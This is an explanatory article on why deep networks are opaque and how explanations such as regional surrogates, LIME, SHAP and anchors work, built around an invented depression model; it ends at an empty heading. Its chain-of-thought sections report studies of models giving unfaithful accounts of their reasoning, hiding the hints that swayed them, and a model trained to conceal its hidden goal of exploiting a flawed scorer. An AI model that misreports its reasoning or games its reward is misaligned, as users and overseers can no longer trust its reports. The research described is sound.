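# Why deep learning models cannot explain their outputs, and how to study their behaviour in different regions of input space

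## What is a black-box model, and what would it mean to explain one?

A black-box model is a computer model that people study only through its inputs and outputs, because its inner workings are hidden from them or they cannot interpret them. Deep neural networks, which underlie most current AI, are the standard example. Doctors, judges and lenders consult black-box models about individual people, and they often want to know what an output is based on before they act on it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to tell them.

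The example throughout is a model that uses a patient's age, smoking and exercise to predict whether the patient has depression. It simplifies an example from *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), which proposed MUSE, a method for describing a model in regions that a user chooses. The paper's networks were trained on the health records of about 33,000 people. The network below is invented and small enough to work through by hand.

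### From input numbers to an output

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages, called layers. The first layer holds the features, which are the measured properties of one input, such as a patient's age. Each later layer consists of small calculating units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, *Deep learning*, 2015). The most popular function replaces any negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units between the input and the output are called "hidden" units, and a network with many layers of them is called "deep".

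The invented depression network has two hidden units. It takes age in decades, so 60 years becomes 6. It takes smoking and exercise as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ \text{age} + 2 \times \text{smoking} - 6)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{exercise})$$

$$\text{score} = h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$$

A score above zero produces the label "depression", and any other score produces "healthy". For a 60-year-old smoker who exercises, the first unit gives 6 + 2 − 6 = 2, the second gives 0, and the score is 1, so the label is "depression". If the same person did not smoke, the first unit would give 0, the score would be −1, and the label would be "healthy".

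Eleven numbers define this network, including the constants and the weights that are zero. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical deep-learning system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights.

### What "learns by itself" leaves out

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through repeated small corrections. The network receives an example and produces a score, and an error measure records how far that score is from the desired one. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. It uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

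Suppose a doctor has found the 60-year-old smoker healthy, and the desired score for a healthy patient is −1. The network gave 1. The error, defined as half the squared difference, is 2. The gradient for the weight on $h_1$ in the last formula is the difference (2) times the value of $h_1$ (2), or 4. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient lowers that weight from 1 to 0.8. This change alone lowers the score to 0.6 and the error to 1.28. The weight on $h_2$ does not change, because $h_2$ was zero for this patient and did not contribute to the error.

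Real training corrects all the weights together. A procedure called backpropagation carries the error backwards from the output layer to the first. Training repeats this on many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Developers then measure performance on a test set, which contains examples not used in training.

Such a network learns only partly by itself. Before training begins, developers and data workers collect, clean and curate the data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In the depression example, somebody also decided which patients to include and whose diagnosis counts as the correct answer. People also choose the error measure, which sets the goal. They design the rule for changing the weights too, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI*.

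People do not choose the properties that the network computes between input and output, which are called its internal features. LeCun and colleagues report that in image networks, the first layer typically learns to detect edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects. In the depression network, $h_1$ is an internal feature that combines age and smoking, with smoking counting for as much as twenty extra years of age. We can describe this feature in words because it combines only two variables, although medicine has no name for it. Features in a large network combine far more variables.

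### Secret models and unreadable models

A model is called a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary and outsiders cannot see it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes these two cases, though some models fit both.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that U.S. courts use in bail and parole decisions, is an example of a model that is secret but not very complex. Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, and notes that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS and may not be able to run cases through it. Rudin adds that a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it more complicated than necessary, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a simple one.

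A model can also be a black box to people who can see all its weights. Anthropic has full access to its language model Claude, yet Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies Claude learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Publishing the weights of such a model, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, removes the secrecy but does not make the model understandable. It remains hard to understand because of how networks store what they have learned.

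Jenna Burrell made a similar distinction in 2016 and added a third source of opacity, the user's lack of technical training. *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies Burrell's scheme to medicine. A doctor may face all three at once if the vendor keeps the model secret, she has no training in machine learning, and even an expert with full access could not interpret the model.

Secrecy and unreadability have different remedies. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers too easily excuse deliberate secrecy by pointing to trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system, and that public debate overstates the technical obstacle. They note that a company can disclose a good deal even about an unreadable model, including how its error rates differ between groups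 of people. But a court order cannot make a network readable. For that problem, researchers have developed post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Many of these procedures work without access to the weights. MUSE uses only a table of cases and the label the model gave each one, so it also works on a secret model if someone can obtain that table.

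### Input space and its regions

A model's input space (or feature space) is the set of all combinations of feature values that it could receive. For patients aged 18 to 90 in whole years, the depression example has 73 × 2 × 2 = 292 combinations, and a researcher could list the label for each. But thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so any readable account of a model has to describe groups of inputs.

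A region is a part of input space defined by conditions on features. For example, "smokers over 50" is a region with two conditions, smoking = yes and age > 50. Lakkaraju and colleagues define regions this way, with each condition made up of a feature, an operator and a value, and call each region a "subspace".

The word "subspace" can be confusing because it has a specific meaning in linear algebra, where it is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Researchers who look inside networks use it in that sense for sets of activations, the values that hidden units take. In the depression network, the 60-year-old smoker has the activations (2, 0). The activations of all patients with $h_2 = 0$ lie on a line through the origin of that two-dimensional space, which is a linear subspace. "Smokers over 50" is a block of possible patients rather than a linear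 subspace, and a doctor can tell from a patient's file who belongs to it.

Networks also divide their input space into many pieces that nobody specified. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) notes that a network whose units replace negative sums with zero follows a single linear formula within each piece and switches formula at the borders. In the depression network, the first unit is zero for everyone aged 40 or younger, whether or not they smoke, so within that group the score depends on exercise alone. This piece is easy to describe, but in general the pieces need not match any group a doctor would recognise.

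### Local, global and regional explanations

Many post hoc explanations are surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one. A one-line surrogate for the depression network might be "patients who do not exercise are labelled depressed, and all others are labelled healthy".

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a model on a part $A$ of the input space as a second model that has low complexity and makes few errors in imitating the first on $A$. The different kinds of explanation all fit this definition and differ in the choice of $A$.

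A local explanation accounts for one prediction, so $A$ is a small neighbourhood around a single input. For the 60-year-old who smokes and exercises, the explanation might be that smoking determined the label, and that the model would have labelled the same patient healthy if they didn't smoke.

In a global explanation, $A$ is everything the model is meant to handle. The one-line exercise rule is a rough global explanation of the depression network.

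A regional explanation sets $A$ by conditions on features and accounts for the model within those limits: "among patients aged 51 to 70 who exercise, smokers get the label depression and non-smokers do not". Amoukou and Brunel present regional explanations as a bridge between the other two kinds, since one account serves every member of a group whose members the model treats alike. Set side by side, regional accounts can cover the whole input space. For the depression network three age bands are enough:

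| Age | Exercises, does not smoke | Exercises and smokes | Does not exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or younger | healthy | healthy | depression |
| 51 to 70 | healthy | depression | depression |
| Over 70 | depression | depression | depression |

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) requires every input to belong to exactly one region, while Lakkaraju and colleagues allow some overlap between regions but penalise it.

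### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 200 patients exercise and still get the label "depression". The one-line exercise rule then matches the network on the other 170, a fidelity of 85 per cent. The rule disagrees with the network on every exercising smoker over 50 and every exercising patient over 70, and these patients account for all 30 mismatches.

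The table, by contrast, matches the network's label for every possible patient, so the clinic could use it instead of the network. Rudin makes this point about perfect explanations in general: if a readable account reproduced a model completely, nobody would need the model. A surrogate for a large network that is short enough to read will usually disagree with the network on some inputs.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. This is a stricter requirement than fidelity, and even perfect fidelity does not guarantee it. Suppose that among the clinic's patients aged 40 or younger, the smokers happen to be exactly the people who do not exercise. The rule "smokers get the label depression" then reproduces every label in that group, even though smoking has no influence on the network's score at those ages. If one of the smokers took up running, the network's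 label would change to "healthy", but the rule would still give the label "depression".

Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but both features correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite well with a rule about race, and a judge who read the rule would misunderstand what the model computes.

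A model's description of how it reached an answer can also differ from what it computed. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so checking the answer would not have revealed the difference.

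Researchers use the word "faithful" loosely. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues call an explanation faithful, but they measure whether its labels match the model's, which is fidelity.

### What the doctor wants to know

Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a doctor who asks how the depression model makes its predictions for patients with different exercise and smoking habits. She must decide when to rely on the model, so she needs to know for which patients its logic differs and for which she should not trust it.

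A regional explanation with high fidelity provides much of what the first part requires. In the table, smoking has no effect on the label for patients aged 50 or younger, but it determines the label for those aged 51 to 70 who exercise. The second part requires information that no surrogate contains. Fidelity measures only how closely the surrogate matches the model, so a surrogate can accurately describe a bad model. To find out where the model errs, the doctor needs correct diagnoses to compare with its labels.

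The doctor can at least use the description to decide where to look first. According to the bottom row of the table, the model labels every patient over 70 "depression", whatever they do. After reading that row, she will want to check the files of her healthy 75-year-old patients.

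## Why can a deep network not say how it reached its output?

The depression network outputs one number and no explanation. Most networks that classify patients, loan applications or images also give no explanation. Anyone who wants the reason has to look for it in the weights and activations, which are not labelled. Language models, however, output text, so a user can ask one how it reached its answer. The reply is sometimes accurate, but nothing in standard training guarantees it.

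### Training rewards only the output

The program that trains the depression network never checks whether $h_1$ means anything to a doctor. All sets of weights that produce the right scores have equally low error, even those no person could follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls this the root cause of the trouble with post hoc explanation. Standard training does not require internal parts to have a human meaning, so methods that search for such parts afterwards may be searching for something that does not exist.

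Addition is a good example because everyone knows the school method and can compare it with the model's. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent each number as a position on a helix, a curve that circles round as it climbs. To add two numbers, the models combine the two positions into the position of the sum. The circular part works rather like a clock face. On a face with ten marks, moving 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

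*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports a cruder rule in four other language models. These models write the answer to a sum from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before working out the carries, and they look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 256, the middle digits add up to 9, which is too small to carry on its own, so the rule gives 3 as the first digit. But 7 + 6 carries a 1 into the middle column, which then carries as well, so the correct answer is 403. The errors occurred precisely in sums of this kind. The models get other sums right, and a user who saw only those would have no reason to suspect an unusual method.

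Networks trained on the same data for the same task can reach the right answers by different methods. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with nearly identical accuracy led to contradictory explanations of the same output, with a feature counting for it in one network and against it in another. A hospital that retrained its model on the same records could get the same accuracy but different reasons for the outputs.

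### Superposition

Unlike $h_1$, a single unit in a language model typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

A small invented case shows how this can work. A network reads clinic notes and has two hidden units to record three topics:

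| The note mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| asthma | 1 | 0 |
| a fracture | 0 | 1 |
| pregnancy | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three topics. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 and setting negative results to zero gives 1 for asthma and 0 for the other two. Subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 in the same way gives 1 only for fractures, and subtracting the asthma result from unit 1 gives 1 only for pregnancy. This fails for a patient who has both asthma and a fracture, because her note switches on both units and the next layer gives the result for pregnancy. If few notes mention both conditions, these mistakes raise the average error only slightly, and the network can represent a third topic without another unit.

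A researcher who inspects unit 1 will find it active for both asthma and pregnancy, which have no obvious connection. She will not find a single unit for pregnancy, because the network spreads it over both units. The network represents a topic as a pattern across units, or in geometric terms a direction, and the direction for pregnancy is (1, 1). Two units leave room for very few directions before they interfere with each other. With thousands of units, a network can fit far more directions than it has units while keeping the overlap between any two of them small. As a result, nobody can interpret the network one unit at a time, and the weights do not come with a list of the directions.

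### A patchwork of linear pieces

Superposition concerns what the units stand for. A network can be hard to summarise even when every unit is clear, because its formula changes from place to place. The function that replaces negative sums with zero has the name ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Consider a network with one input and two such units:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

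Below 0, both units output zero, so $f(x) = 0$ and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are active, and

$$f(x) = x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x,$$

with a slope of −1.

Suppose $x$ is the dose of a drug and $f(x)$ is the predicted benefit. Doses of 0.5 and 1.5 both give a predicted benefit of 0.5, but a slight increase in dose raises the prediction at 0.5 and lowers it at 1.5. There is therefore no single answer to how the dose affects the prediction, even though the network has only two units and can be fully described in four lines of school algebra.

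The number of pieces grows with the size of the network, and depth matters more than width. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so $n$ units give at most $n + 1$ pieces. Stacked layers can give many more. The function $g(x) = 2f(x)$ rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 at $x = 2$. If a second copy of $g$ takes the first copy's output as its input, the second rises and falls once as the first rises from 0 to 2, and again as the first falls. The result has two peaks and four pieces between 0 and 2. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies, with 20 units in all, make 1,024 pieces, while 20 units in a single layer make at most 21.

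More inputs raise the numbers again. One layer of $n$ units with $d$ inputs can cut the input space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

pieces. For 20 units this is 211 with two inputs and 616,666 with ten. These are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces.

A program could print the linear formula for the piece that contains a given patient, but the formula would have one coefficient for every input and would hold only as far as the nearest border, which might be a few months of age away. The borders are also hard to describe, because the one set by $h_1$ depends on age and smoking together, and those set by units in deeper layers bend. Popular shortcuts do not reliably recover the formula either. Amoukou and Brunel prove that one widely used kind of local explanation can give weight to features that the formula ignores.

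The division into linear pieces does not hold exactly for language models, because their attention layers move information between words and multiply activations by one another.

### Asking a language model

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Claude was asked how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, as people do, but its internal paths never carried one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process, the weight corrections of backpropagation.

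Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may be the wrong test, though. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and those steps could be how they actually reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that this was true in some cases but not in others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 64 as one step of a problem, its internal computation matched the step it wrote, and it reached the correct answer whatever answer the user suggested. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not readily calculate, and the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. Internally, it had started from the user's 4 and divided by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently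 arrived at the new one.

To measure how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

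Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the option; in another, the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In others, the option appeared in a supposed answer key, the grading system or a hacked database. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied openly on the hint.

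The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

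The choice of scoring standard matters a lot. Young also scored the answers with a second method. It accepted any reasoning that contained tell-tale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Source of the hint | Reasoning relies openly on the hint (%) | Phrase search, then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
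| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every model that followed the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but in almost half of these cases the judge did not find that the reasoning depended on that opinion. A chain of thought can mention an influence but give other grounds for choosing the option it favours.

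The disclosure rates may also be somewhat too low, because the experiment has no runs with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them after any change of wording, and some of those switches will land on the hinted option by chance. The experiment would count each of them as an undisclosed influence of the hint.

A doctor who read only the final answer would usually not learn what had swayed it. A keyword search, which was a rougher method than the judge, found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A more mundane possible explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, which left little reason to discuss hints.

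The problem also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. If it supports each answer with a different plausible argument, the two arguments cannot both have determined its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but still sometimes gave unfaithful reasoning.

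### Can a model observe its own states?

A model's self-report can be true by luck. If Claude had happened to add numbers by the method taught in school, its explanation would have been correct even though it came from textbooks. For a report to count as introspection, the internal state it describes has to cause the report. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too.

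Lindsey and colleagues ran such an experiment on a simple self-report, the model's statement that it cannot answer. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to internal features that are active by default in conversations with a user and push the model towards declining. Familiar names activate other features that suppress the default ones, so the model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially strengthened these "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation, the model named a sport, apparently at random. Its original reply therefore depended on an internal signal about familiarity, as an honest statement of ignorance should.

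The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than natural activations. Still, the account fits an older finding by Kadavath and colleagues, which Young cites, that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Both results concern whether a model can answer. Reporting how it answers is harder, as the addition case showed, so a model that accurately reports whether it can answer may still misreport how it does so.

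Training can also discourage a model from disclosing what influences its outputs. Marks and colleagues built a model with the hidden goal of getting high scores from the flawed scoring program used in its training, and penalised it for mentioning the flaws. It learned not to reveal them when asked. A similar problem can arise less deliberately. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that exploited hints, the models used the hints more and more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

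### How far researchers can read the internals

If a network's self-reports are unreliable, researchers can examine its computation instead. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by taking apart the network's internal workings. It can succeed completely for very small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fully verified a model that only adds whole numbers, including how it handles rare cases.

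Studying a commercial language model requires a less direct approach. To avoid superposition, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that imitates the model's ordinary units using 30 million internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to a single recognisable thing, so the researchers could name many of them by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another in producing the answer, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it there.

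In one test, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The same method worked on a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and ended with a question about which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was "visual disturbances". Its internal features included a group for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. Suppressing that group changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had also represented. The doctor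 in the depression example would like something close to this, an intermediate diagnosis and an experiment confirming that it affected the answer.

The method does not reliably explain an output. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. They say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of the model's behaviour that the method explains must be smaller than a quarter. Some of the gaps are built into the method. It includes error terms for whatever the replacement model fails to imitate, and nobody can interpret those terms. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem.

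These figures date from March 2025 and concern a model released in October 2024. Work from 2026 has raised doubts about a closely related tool, the sparse autoencoder, which also breaks activations down into readable features. Madsen and colleagues cite a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features. On two common tests, autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the computation. The Texas and preeclampsia experiments provide stronger evidence, because changing the original model changed its answer as predicted.

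### Language models built to be readable

If a network is opaque because of its training objective, changing that objective should make it less opaque. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They first built a list of human concepts by having language models tag millions of documents and merging the tags into about 33,700 named concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. A separate program then marked which concepts occur in each passage of the training text.

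The model has an extra layer just before its output. This layer rebuilds the network's final activations as a sum of concepts, and only that sum reaches the output. The score of each possible next word therefore splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

Each named concept adds to a word's score its activation, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its weight for that word. If "diabetes" has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 5 for the word "insulin", it adds 4.5 to that word's score. There are three unnamed concepts for every named one, and these are patterns the model learns on its own. The remainder covers whatever the concepts do not. Besides the usual text prediction, training rewards the model for activating the named concepts that the passage contains and for keeping the remainder small.

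After the main phases of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of these contributions. This figure does not measure how much of an output a reader could follow in words, because it includes the unnamed concepts, which have no description. The names are reasonably good. Volunteers who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases and noise in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names above names that other people had written.

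Because the concepts take part in the computation, a user can also strengthen or weaken them. At first, adjusting about a third of the less common concepts had no effect at any strength, because training had not included such interventions. Further training with these interventions made the text more fluent and the chosen concept more evident in it.

The concept layer takes up about 4 per cent of the weights, and that share shrinks as models grow. Its effect on performance is harder to measure. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer and concluded that it lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent, with a mean of about 58. The gap widened after all the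 models had learned to follow instructions: Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, against a mean of about 45 for five comparable models. Because the other models also differ from Steerling-8B in training data and computing power, the gap could overstate or understate the effect of the concept layer.

When the team tried dropping the remainder and forcing every output through the concepts, the model lost so much ability that they kept the remainder.

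Opacity is therefore partly a product of standard training, since a different training target made the last step of a capable model readable to a useful degree. In Steerling-8B, a reader can see that "diabetes" raised the score of "insulin", but an ordinary deep network still computes how active "diabetes" is, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can understand that earlier computation.

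## What do explanations of one prediction, or of the average, leave out?

Most people who rely on a black-box model cannot retrain it to be more readable or trace its internal features, but they can often change the inputs and see how the output changes. The standard explanation tools automate this. LIME, SHAP and anchors explain one prediction at a time. Partial dependence plots show how a model responds to a feature on average, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show that response case by case.

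These tools can produce very different numbers for the same model. A model with two features is enough to show why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1x_2$$

The formula is one term of a larger example in *GRANITE*, a paper by Herbinger and colleagues on why explanations disagree. Suppose it predicts how much a drug will help a patient. The first feature, $x_1$, is the patient's dose minus the average dose, so its average is 0. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for carriers of a certain gene variant and −1 for everyone else. Half of the patients are carriers, and they get the same range of doses as the others. The model predicts that a higher dose helps carriers and harms non-carriers. The patient in the example is a carrier whose dose is one unit above average, so $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and the output is 3.

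### The average and the curves behind it

To draw a partial dependence plot for the dose, a program sets every patient's dose to the same value, leaves the other features alone, runs the model on all the patients and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for other doses. With $n$ patients, the height of the curve at dose $v$ is

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x_2^{(i)}\right)$$

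where $x_2^{(i)}$ is the gene value of patient $i$. At a dose of 1, the model gives 3 for carriers and −3 for the others, and the average is 0. The outputs cancel in the same way at every dose, so the plot is a flat line at 0. This is correct as a statement about averages: if the hospital raised everyone's dose, the average predicted benefit would not change. But a doctor who concluded that the dose does not matter would be wrong about every patient.

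Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. These plots show one curve for each patient. The carrier's curve is $3x_1$, a line with a slope of 3, and a non-carrier's curve has a slope of −3. The partial dependence plot is the average of all these curves.

The same thing happens with trained models. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose by 5 per unit of one feature when another feature was positive, and fell by 5 per unit when it was negative. They trained a model on the data. Its partial dependence plot suggested that the feature had no meaningful effect, but the ICE curves rose for some points and fell for others. In a model of Boston house prices, the partial dependence plot for the age of homes was also nearly flat. When the researchers coloured the ICE curves by the number of rooms, they found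 that the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall with age in areas with smaller ones.

They had to choose the number of rooms themselves. As Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, ICE curves can show that a feature's effect varies, but not which other feature causes the variation. An older measure, the H-statistic, gives the share of the variation in a model's outputs that comes from interactions between one feature and all the others. For the dose it is 1, the maximum, so the doctor can tell that she shouldn't trust the flat line, but not which patients benefit.

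Both kinds of plot also require running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. To draw a curve for age, the program will compute the model's output for a pregnant patient aged 80. A flexible model can give almost any output for such a patient, and the average includes that output.

### LIME fits a line near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction in four steps:

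1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME removes words, and for an image it greys out patches.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few features, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible.

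The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For the drug model, a simple version of LIME could draw its copies from the patient population and use both features. If $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to carriers with a dose close to 1. The coefficient for the dose is then about 3, which is the slope of the carrier's ICE curve.

The standard software for tables of data also divides the range of each feature into four bins and reports the effect of being in the same bin as the original input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe this step in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and prove that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Suppose one of the age bins in the depression example runs from 61 to 90. Two non-smokers aged 61 and 75 who both exercise would then get the same explanation, although the network labels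 one healthy and the other depressed.

### SHAP divides the output among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the patient's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Because these changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

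Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $p$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets that do not contain $j$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

In the drug model, the expected output is 0 when nothing is known. It is still 0 when only the dose is known, because the patient may or may not be a carrier, and 0 when only the gene is known, because the average dose is 0. When both are known, it is 3. Whichever feature comes second therefore gets the whole 3, and each comes second in half of the orders:

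$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 = 1.5$$

An equal split is reasonable, since neither feature has any effect without the other. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only division with three properties. First, the shares and the average output add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

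However, a feature's SHAP value is its share of the output and doesn't show how the output would change if the feature changed. A non-carrier with a dose one unit below average also has an output of 3 and SHAP values of 1.5 and 1.5. The two patients' explanations are identical, even though a higher dose would improve the carrier's prediction and worsen the non-carrier's.

### Anchors give a rule

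Two years after LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction by a rule that is enough to guarantee it in nearly all cases. For a rule $A$ that the input $x$ satisfies, they define

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A)$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered input. An anchor is a rule with a precision of at least 95 per cent (or another chosen threshold), and the program looks for one with high coverage.

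Anchors explain labels, so suppose the drug model outputs only "helps" or "does not help", and half of the doses are above average. The rule "carrier" has a precision of 50 per cent, because among carriers the drug helps only those with an above-average dose. The rule "dose above average" also has a precision of 50 per cent. Combining the two conditions gives a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 25 per cent. The combined rule shows the interaction, but it omits that the drug also helps non-carriers with a low dose, and it does not show how large the effects are.

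The program cannot try every rule, so it starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on sampled inputs, and takes more samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart.

### Five correct results and no description

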